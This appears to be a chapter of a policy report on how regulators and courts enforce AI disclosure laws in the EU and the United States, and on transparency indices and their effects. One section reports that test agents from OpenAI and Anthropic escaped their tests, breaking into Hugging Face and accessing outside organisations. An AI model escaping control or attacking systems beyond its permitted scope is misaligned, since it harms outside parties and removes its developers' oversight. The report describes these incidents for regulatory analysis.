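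## Penalties and enforcement by regulators and courts

An annotator or engineer who reports a false disclosure needs an authority that can investigate and punish the developer. The European Commission has had strong powers over developers of general-purpose models since August 2026, but so far it has used them mainly to ask questions. The American disclosure laws carry much smaller penalties, and a developer in the United States may have more to fear from copyright owners who read its disclosure than from officials if it fails to publish one.

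### How the EU pursues a breach

If the Polish firm that sells emergency triage software asks its model's developer which tests covered Polish medical text and gets no answer within 14 days, it can complain to the AI Office. According to the European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026), the firm must explain why it counts as a downstream developer and give officials enough information to assess the complaint. It should therefore attach its unanswered letter. The firm can write in Polish but cannot stay anonymous, which may deter a firm that still depends on the developer. The developer's own employees can report anonymously through a separate whistleblower tool.

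The AI Office usually begins by talking to the developer. The European Commission calls these talks "a first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough. The next step is a request for information. Article 91 of the EU AI Act requires the request to set a deadline and state the fines for a false or incomplete answer. Lawyers may reply for the developer, but the developer remains responsible for the answer.

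According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 92 Power to Conduct Evaluations*, the AI Office can evaluate a model, after consulting the AI Board, if the developer's answers are insufficient or to investigate systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists what officials can demand access to, including source code, weights, hosting infrastructure and anything else the developer's employees can use. Officials can also require the developer to switch off logs that would show what they tested. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, unlike METR, which works inside Anthropic by invitation.

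The Commission may appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. It must consider whether they have had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months, so an agreement with OpenAI would count against appointing Apollo Research. The regulation's list of what can be accessed does not mention training data, so an official who doubts a training-data summary would probably have to request the developer's records instead.

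*Article 93* then lets the European Commission ask a developer to comply with its documentation duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Polish firm would want the first of these, because a recall would leave its software without a model. In urgent cases involving serious danger, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if it makes an initial finding that the developer broke the law.

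Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the rules up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before imposing a fine, the Commission opens proceedings, sends the developer its preliminary findings and allows at least 21 days for a reply. The developer can submit up to 50 pages of argument, plus evidence, and can ask to see the Commission's file. When setting the fine, the Commission must consider how serious the breach was, how long it lasted and any commitments the developer made under the Code of Practice. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

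A developer risks the same maximum fine for misleading the Commission as for the original breach. A company that forgot to update a form could therefore make its position much worse by fabricating an earlier version. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* gives a lower maximum of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 sets no separate maximum for this. The 1% figure comes from a different article, which covers false answers to national authorities.

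The Commission has five years from the breach to impose a fine. Each formal step, such as a request for information, restarts this period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in court.

### The first requests

Accounts of the AI Office's first requests for information give different dates because they describe different events. Mätzler, whose firm represents developers in the EU and who was therefore well placed to know, dates the requests to 24 August 2026 in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Four days later, Axios' *Europe's AI Act gets real* reported that the office had not yet pursued any company for misconduct. Both can be right, since a request for information is not an accusation and the Commission had not announced the requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, wrote about the enforcement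 effort on LinkedIn that weekend. On 1 September the Commission said it had written to more than 30 companies, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026).

Descriptions of the questions also vary. A Commission spokesman told reporters that they mostly concerned safety and copyright, while MLex reported that they also covered how the companies train their models. According to Mätzler, the office wrote to developers of general-purpose models and asked those whose models pose systemic risk extra questions about their duties under Article 55, which explains the mix of topics.

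The Commission has not named the recipients. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) reports Virkkunen's explanation that some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close dialogue with them. Customers should therefore not judge a developer's compliance by whether it received a request.

According to Mätzler, the AI Office expects developers to have worked out whether the rules cover their models, drafted the documents, appointed a representative if they need one, and either signed the Code or found another way to comply. A developer that recorded its reasoning when it classified its models can answer many of the Office's questions on these points from its files.

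The office has few people to read the replies. Stan (2026) reports that the unit that evaluates models has 36 people (*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), and Pisonero Hernández counts 40 people working on AI safety (*40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The figures are close, so they may describe much the same group at different times. Either way, the office has roughly one specialist for each company that received a request, and the same people have to evaluate models and follow up incidents. The office could save time by starting with missing training-data summaries, because showing that a document doesn't exist takes far less work than showing that it is false.

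### Escaped agents and the research exemption

The AI Office later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had escaped from tests. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic's had gained access to three outside organisations. According to a Euronews report cited in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), both companies volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests. Virkkunen said in Dublin on 14 October that the office's requests covered "security, external evaluation and monitoring how models are used". Five days earlier, the European Commission's panel of independent scientific advisers had held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to its *AI scientific panel* page. The panel can formally alert the AI Office to a systemic risk, which can also lead to an investigation.

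Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. The Act exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7 general purpose AI models* (2024) quotes the Act's preamble, which also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before they reach the market. OpenAI could argue that its prototype fits this description.

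But the exemption has limits. Stan reports that one of the two OpenAI models was Sol, the company's flagship. If OpenAI was already selling Sol in the EU, the preamble's exception for models not yet on the market would not cover it. The Act's exemption for pre-release testing also excludes tests in "real world conditions". The agents attacked real systems, but the drafters seem to have meant planned field trials, so this is a weaker argument for denying the exemption. People familiar with the case gave Bloomberg a third theory, that the incidents could show a failure to assess risks during internal research.

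Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission could open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who said that the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. If proceedings open, the companies' answers could matter as much as the incidents, because even if the Commission lost the argument about research, it might still be able to fine a company that misled it.

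### What American states can impose

The table compares the largest penalties for a company with annual revenue of 20 billion, in euros or dollars.

| Law | Who can seek the penalty | Maximum | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 3% (€600 million) |
| California SB 53 | Attorney general | $1 million per violation | 0.005% |
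| New York RAISE Act, from 2027 | Attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005%, then 0.015% |
| California AB 2013, through the Unfair Competition Law | Attorney general and some local prosecutors | $2,500 per violation | About 0.00001% |

These are maximum fines, and the Commission might fine a first offender much less than 3%. But a developer with annual revenue of 20 billion takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes, and the gap between that amount and €600 million is large enough to affect how much a company spends on compliance.

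SB 53's fines apply only to large frontier developers. These developers can be fined for failing to publish or file a required document, failing to report an incident, making a prohibited misleading statement, or breaking their own frontier framework. The law sets no fine for a smaller frontier developer that never publishes its short transparency report. California could perhaps use its Unfair Competition Law against such a developer, since that law covers business practices that break other laws.

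AB 2013 sets no penalty and names no agency to enforce it, so its enforcement depends entirely on the Unfair Competition Law. Loring (2026) concludes in *When Courts Become the Regulator* that AB 2013's force depends on whether the attorney general has the staff and the will to act on it. The statute remains enforceable while xAI's appeal against it continues.

The $2,500 limit may also understate the risk, because nobody knows how a court would count violations. One missing summary could count as a single violation, or as one for each model, day or customer. In 2022, a California appeal court upheld penalties of $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of surgical mesh, counting about 240,000 misleading communications at $1,250 each. A missing summary is harder to count than brochures handed to doctors, but a prosecutor could still argue for more than one violation.

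Private citizens can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law, but only if they lost money because of the missing disclosure, as Shen and colleagues point out. A novelist's loss comes from the copying of her book, not from the missing disclosure. She could win only an order to comply or the return of her money, so she would do better to sue for copyright infringement.

### The complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex

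The first well-known allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, five weeks after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high. The Midas Project argued that the framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

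OpenAI told *Fortune* that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require those safeguards only when a model combined high cybersecurity capability with the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had that ability. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no public finding appears to have followed.

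Anyone can check part of the company's reply by reading the framework to see whether it contains the extra condition, but only OpenAI's tests can show how long the model could work unaided. The case also exposes a weakness in SB 53, which makes a company's published promises enforceable but lets the company write them. After this complaint, a careful lawyer would advise a developer to make its next framework either clearer or vaguer, and a vaguer one is easier to comply with. A fixed minimum set by the state would remove much of that choice.

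### California's suit against OpenAI

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face break-in. The central allegation, according to the *Los Angeles Times*, is that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Because this claim concerns how OpenAI ran its tests, California could prove it without showing that any document was late, missing or false. The suit is therefore a poor test of whether disclosure duties work. SB 53's reporting rule would also be a difficult basis for the suit, since a state official had told legislators in August that the event fell below the reporting threshold.

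OpenAI's disclosures may still matter as evidence. The company wrote in August that early warning signs "should have" led to an earlier response, which is close to what a plaintiff would want to prove. If California relies on that sentence, other developers may publish less after their own incidents or have lawyers remove every admission first. A rule specifying what an incident report must contain would limit how much they could leave out.

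### False claims about AI products

American authorities have had more success with older laws against deceiving customers. These laws apply to any company that makes a specific claim, whether or not an AI law required that claim.

In April 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, brought a case against Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. Workado advertised the tool as 98% accurate, but independent testing on general text found it was 53% accurate, little better than chance. The FTC also alleged that Workado had misdescribed the training data. The company said it had used many kinds of writing, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but it had built the model to classify academic text, which would explain the tool's poor accuracy on other text.

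IntelliVision, a maker of face-recognition software, settled a similar case in December 2024. The FTC alleged that the company claimed to have trained its software on millions of faces when it had used images of about 100,000 people, and that it lacked adequate evidence for its claim of zero racial or gender bias. In September 2024, the Texas attorney general settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals a tool for summarising patients' records. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the state alleged was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures.

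None of these three companies paid a fine. The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though a company that breaks a settlement order can be fined more than $50,000 for each violation. The orders required the companies to have evidence for future claims, which helps a clinic comparing products but does little for customers who have already bought one. Enforcement also depends on who runs the agency. In December 2025 the FTC cancelled an earlier order against Rytr, an AI writing service, because of the Trump administration's policy on AI.

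The cases show developers that specific claims carry more legal risk than vague ones. Claims such as "98% accurate" or "millions of faces" can be proved false, whereas "our datasets may include copyrighted material" cannot. Consumer law therefore makes exact claims more reliable, but it also gives cautious companies a reason to avoid them. Requiring companies to publish particular figures, such as the error rate on a named test, would correct that incentive.

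### When a penalty is cheaper than candour

Shen and colleagues argue that a developer that used unlicensed books may rationally break a disclosure rule, because the penalty is smaller than the copyright or privacy claims that honest disclosure would invite.

Suppose a developer trained a model on a collection of pirated books. It estimates that naming the collection would raise its chance of paying a $1.5 billion settlement, the amount Anthropic paid in 2025, from 40% to 70%. Disclosure would then add $450 million to its expected costs (30% of $1.5 billion). In California, the penalty for not disclosing might be $2,500, or a few million dollars if a court counted many separate violations.

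The EU's maximum fine is large enough to deter developers, but only if they expect to pay it. Treating a euro as equal to a dollar, a company with a turnover of 20 billion would save money by not disclosing unless it thought the chance of the full €600 million fine was above 75%. A company seems unlikely to put the chance that high while a few dozen people supervise the whole industry.

The calculation leaves out several risks of staying silent. A court may order the developer to produce the records anyway, and the concealment might then persuade a jury that the developer knew it was infringing. In the United States, wilful infringement raises the maximum statutory damages from $30,000 to $150,000 for each work. The Commission can also order a company to comply or withdraw its model, which could cost far more than a fine.

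Most developers can publish a summary that is too vague to help plaintiffs but complete enough to make a prosecutor hesitate. This is probably a better explanation than deliberate defiance of the law for the poor grades that the Dublin researchers gave most summaries. Higher fines for missing documents would not make the summaries more specific. Regulators would have to reject vague entries and say publicly what they had expected instead.

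### What happened to food labels

Campaigners for AI disclosure often use the nutrition label as their model. Shen and colleagues found that American enforcement of food labelling sets a poor example. Standard nutrition labels date from 1973. Two main agencies share the work under at least six statutes and use different definitions, while the Federal Trade Commission polices advertising. Together they face hundreds of thousands of claims. From 1998 to 2008, the Food and Drug Administration obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

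Both agencies also stopped the kind of random testing that had exposed wrong vitamin figures in 1994. Shoppers still saw labels on the packets and had no way to tell that manufacturers were now largely responsible for checking them. Without random tests, nobody can say whether the labels became less accurate, but manufacturers have less reason to correct errors that are unlikely to be found.

Competitors have filled only part of the gap. Federal law lets rival companies, but not consumers, sue over food labels. In 2014 the Supreme Court allowed POM Wonderful, a pomegranate juice company, to sue Coca-Cola over a drink that contained very little pomegranate, but a jury found for Coca-Cola two years later. Shen and colleagues wrongly describe the suit as successful. AI developers may be even less willing to sue one another over training data, since a developer that sues can expect questions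 about its own data.

Food companies found that they could comply by disclosing too much. After the United States required labels to declare sesame as an allergen, more products listed it, because companies risked less by declaring sesame than by missing a trace of it. Some bakeries added sesame flour to bread that had never contained it. An AI developer could likewise protect itself by answering "yes" to every question about copyrighted and personal data, but its answers would not help anyone who wants to avoid such data.

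The comparison between food labels and AI disclosures fails when regulators try to verify them. A food inspector can test a carton of juice without the manufacturer's help, but an inspector of training data needs the company's files, which may no longer exist. AI disclosures are therefore likely to become unverifiable sooner than food labels.

The Commission has far fewer companies to inspect than the FDA, which could never test every product in every supermarket. The Commission's first requests went to little more than 30 companies. Suppose the AI Office chose five of 30 developers at random each year and traced a sample of each one's training files to their sources. The Commission can normally impose a fine within five years. A developer's chance of avoiding inspection for that long would be (25/30)^5, or about 40%, so it would have about a 60% chance of being inspected at least once. It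 could not know in advance which year to put its records in order.

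## How much companies disclose, and what difference it makes

The fullest figures on how much AI developers disclose come from university researchers, because regulators have only begun to ask for this information. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford, has scored large developers three times. The average score was 37 out of 100 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 40.69 in 2025. Nearly two-thirds of the 2025 fall came from a change in which companies the researchers scored, so the averages exaggerate any decline in how much individual companies disclose.

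### How the Index works

A company earns one point for each of 100 indicators that its disclosures satisfy. In the 2025 edition, 34 indicators cover what went into the company's main model, such as data, labour and computing. Another 30 cover the model itself, including its tests and risks, and 36 cover its release and use. All indicators count equally, so a company gets as much credit for disclosing an organisation chart as for disclosing how much computing went into its model. The researchers check whether a disclosure contains the required information, but not whether that information is true.

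In 2023 the researchers searched for public information themselves. In 2024 they asked companies to write reports, which could include facts the companies had never published. In 2025 seven companies wrote reports, and the researchers compiled six more from public documents with the help of an AI agent. According to Wan and colleagues, the agent found relevant information that the human searchers had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, so a customer would probably miss that much too.

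Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. They then sent each company its draft scores and invited it to reply. Companies clarified or corrected about 19 indicators each, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average. A score therefore partly reflects how much effort a company put into its reply.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
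|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
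| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |

### What companies keep back

Companies disclosed least about the properties of their training data, such as its size and languages, earning 15% of the available points. They earned 25% for data on how people use their models, 26% for computing, 29% for the models' impact and 31% for how they acquired their data. They did much better on acceptable-use policies (69%), which they need to run a service. No company adequately disclosed the overlap between its training and test data, and only IBM named its sources of licensed data.

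Google told the researchers that exact computing figures, combined with other facts, could help competitors work out its methods. IBM and Writer published their figures. IBM's model was fairly small and cost about $10 million, so IBM probably had less to lose than Google. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, argues that developers could publish how much computing went into each model right away. She points out that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both called for openness with the public in September 2026.

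Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored highest in the 2025 Index. The four of them averaged 68, compared with 30 for the seven that serve both businesses and consumers. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask harder questions because they take on some of a model's risks when they build on it.

Developers of open-weight models scored 50 on average and other developers scored 35, but IBM and AI21 Labs account for that lead. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, whose open models are far better known, averaged about 30. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the information about data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires.

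The seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. Writing a report lets a company add unpublished facts, but secretive companies may also be less willing to write one. To separate the two explanations, the researchers compared scores on six indicators that a company could satisfy only with public material, such as a change log. Companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 of the six points and the rest averaged 3.5, so the report writers were somewhat more open to begin with. The three top scorers all wrote their own reports and sell mainly to businesses, but 13 companies are too few to show which of these matters more.

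### Did disclosure really decline in 2025?

Only nine companies appear in both the 2024 and 2025 editions. Comparing their scores with the averages for all companies splits the 17.2-point fall into three parts.

| Change between 2024 and 2025 | Effect on the average |
|---|---|
| Five companies, averaging about 63, left the Index | −2.6 |
| Four companies, averaging 21.5, joined it | −8.5 |
| The nine companies in both editions scored lower | −6.1 |

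Even the last figure includes Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but had them written by the researchers in 2025. The other seven companies' scores fell by only about two points on average, because large gains at IBM and Writer offset losses at the remaining five.

The indicators had also changed. Of the 100 in the 2025 edition, 55 were new, 36 were altered and nine were the same. Many became stricter. A company could once earn a point by describing its language model as capable of "text generation", but now had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Others became easier; for example, a company could now name its five largest data sources instead of all of them. Nobody can tell from the totals how many points a company lost by disclosing less and how many it lost because the indicators changed.

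The best evidence of a decline is therefore information that companies once disclosed and later withheld. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but didn't name a provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and how much computing power and energy it used. Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but not for Llama 4. Mistral's score fell at least partly because the researchers assessed an open-weight model in 2024 and a closed one in 2025.

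Some of the best-known developers did become more secretive, but the 17-point fall exaggerates the change across the industry. Some writers nevertheless cite the figure without its qualifications. Smith and colleagues, for example, use it as evidence that companies have not improved.

The drop in participation may be more worrying. Fourteen companies wrote reports in 2024, but only seven of them did so again in 2025, and no new company agreed to write one. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined, and one company told the researchers that its team was too busy.

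The researchers had not published a 2026 edition by early December, so the latest scores are for models that companies had chosen by May 2025, such as OpenAI's o3. Wan and colleagues expected the EU's training-data summaries to raise later scores. The Dublin team's grades suggest the improvement may be modest, because many companies now publish a summary but leave its most useful entries vague.

### What changed when researchers published scores

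The Index has led companies to disclose previously unpublished information, on an average of 16.6 indicators each, according to *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024). Several disclosed for the first time how much computing they used to train their models, and others stated that they had used no paid human labour to create data. New disclosures earned AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Writer about half of their points.

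Those facts became public because the researchers asked for them. It is harder to show that the Index changed companies' behavior in general. Bommasani and colleagues caution that companies rarely explain why they change their practices, and usually have several reasons.

Published scores seem to have improved products in one case. In 2018, researchers showed that face-analysis systems from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii made more errors on some groups of people than on others. A follow-up study found much smaller gaps in all three companies' systems, but large gaps in systems from Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not covered. The companies were not chosen at random, but the contrast suggests that publishing a specific, embarrassing number about a named company can make it fix the fault. The Index measures only whether companies disclose, so a company can raise its score without improving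 its model.

### Which readers benefit

In a November 2026 survey, Smith and colleagues found that current practice serves ordinary users worst. They also asked users, builders and policymakers to rate the importance of 13 kinds of information, such as sources and independent audits, and to report whether an AI tool they used provided each one. They converted the importance ratings to a scale of 0 to 100 and subtracted the percentage of people who said the information was available. The average gap was about 35 points for users, 22 for policymakers and 17 for builders.

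All three groups gave similar importance ratings, but the gaps differ because users were less likely to think the information existed. Most users had never heard of model cards or system cards, so some of the information they reported missing may already have been published online. Many people could not answer, including 121 of the 400 when asked about independent audits, and the researchers left those responses out of the calculation.

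The largest gap for users, at 55 points, was in being told how confident the AI is in an answer. Training-data summaries and frontier frameworks would not provide this information. Legislators may also misjudge what users want. A third of policymakers prioritized knowing that content came from AI, the subject of several new labelling laws, but only 13 to 15% of users and builders did. The researchers warn against treating their results as a reason to publish fewer technical documents. They recommend presenting the same information in forms that other people can use.

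### How the AI Act appears on Hugging Face

A second November study, *Studying AI Act Mentions* (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, 2026), searched developers' documentation pages on Hugging Face, called cards, for the AI Act's name and number. It covered every public model, dataset and application the researchers could retrieve that had been created up to 2 September 2026, a month after the European Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models. Two people classified each match by hand.

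Of about 4.2 million cards, 1,394 (roughly one in 3,000) mentioned the Act. In 1,129 of these, the owner addressed compliance or responsibility, usually in a sentence or two. Some owners said they complied, while others told users that compliance was the users' responsibility. The researchers conclude that these statements focus on who is responsible rather than how anyone complies.

The small number of mentions doesn't prove that developers are ignoring the law. Most uploads are probably not general-purpose models, and a developer could publish a perfect training-data summary without naming the Act. The wording of the cards is more revealing, because a sentence that passes responsibility to the user takes almost no effort to write and doesn't help the user comply.

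The study found little sign of outsiders using the disclosures to hold developers to account. Only 15 discussion threads alleged a breach of the Act, and one person, whom others had reported as spam, started ten of them. In another thread, the owner of the image generators Stable Diffusion 2.0 and 2.1 said it had retired both, partly in anticipation of the Act's requirements. That is a change in conduct, though people who relied on those models may not have welcomed it.

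### When compulsory disclosure works elsewhere

Other industries have tried compulsory disclosure for decades, with mixed results. The evidence for the best-known success, restaurant hygiene grades in Los Angeles County, is weaker than it first appeared. The county began requiring restaurants to display a grade by the door in 1998, and in 2003 the economists Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie reported that the grades had cut hospital admissions for food poisoning by about 20%. In 2019 Daniel Ho and colleagues showed that the evidence did not support this finding. A large salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the grades began, and neighbouring counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent improvement.

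Food labels have had a clearer effect on manufacturers than on shoppers. A 2019 review by Shangguan and colleagues, which combined 60 studies, found that labelling reduced people's energy intake by about 7% and the artificial trans fat in products by about 64%. Lawsuits and local bans were also pushing manufacturers to remove trans fat, so labels were not the only cause of that reduction. But a company that must print an unflattering number has a reason to change the recipe, even if few shoppers read the label.

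Disclosure fails most clearly with contract terms. Yannis Bakos, Florencia Marotta-Wurgler and David Trossen tracked visitors to the websites of 90 software sellers and found that only one or two in every thousand shoppers opened the licence agreement. Longer or more complete terms would not have helped the shoppers who never opened them.

Shen and colleagues cite a study of 18 disclosure policies, which found that poor information and loopholes often made them ineffective or even counterproductive. Policies worked better when designed around the people who would use the information. By that standard, most AI disclosures are more like software licences than hygiene grades. They are long, people rarely see them when choosing a product, and few include a number for quick comparison. A clinic's purchasing team might still read them carefully, which would fit the high scores of companies that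 sell to businesses.

The trans-fat example strengthens the case for requiring developers to publish a few comparable figures, such as error rates, that would embarrass them and that they could improve.

### Can disclosure replace stronger rules?

Some critics think disclosure laws can do harm by making stronger rules seem unnecessary. The legal scholar Monika Zalnieriute, cited by Shen and colleagues, argues that "transparency-washing" serves large technology companies by creating an illusion of real change. A company can publish a long document and point to it when legislators propose limits on its conduct, without changing what it does.

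California's recent history partly supports the critics. In 2024 the governor vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm and to be able to shut a model down. SB 53, passed a year later, mainly requires companies to publish their own safety frameworks and follow them. But SB 53 did not displace the stricter bill, which had already failed. It is hard to know whether SB 53 has since weakened support for another attempt.

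Shen and colleagues acknowledge the danger but describe disclosure as a necessary first step. People cannot use their privacy rights against a developer, for example, if they don't know that it trained on their data. The argument is strongest where a law already covers the conduct being disclosed. An author who learns that a developer copied her book can sue for copyright infringement. But an annotator who learns that colleagues elsewhere earn twice as much may have no legal claim, because her employer pays the local minimum wage. She can use the information to bargain, but only a different law would entitle her to a raise.

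Disclosure can also help bring about laws that do not yet exist. The United States required trans fat on labels from 2006, and in 2015 the Food and Drug Administration moved to ban its main source. By then many manufacturers had already removed it, so a ban was cheaper and easier to defend. A similar process may be starting in AI. After Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed the July break-in, California legislators questioned officials about why the state's reporting rule had not applied, and OpenAI now supports a stronger law.
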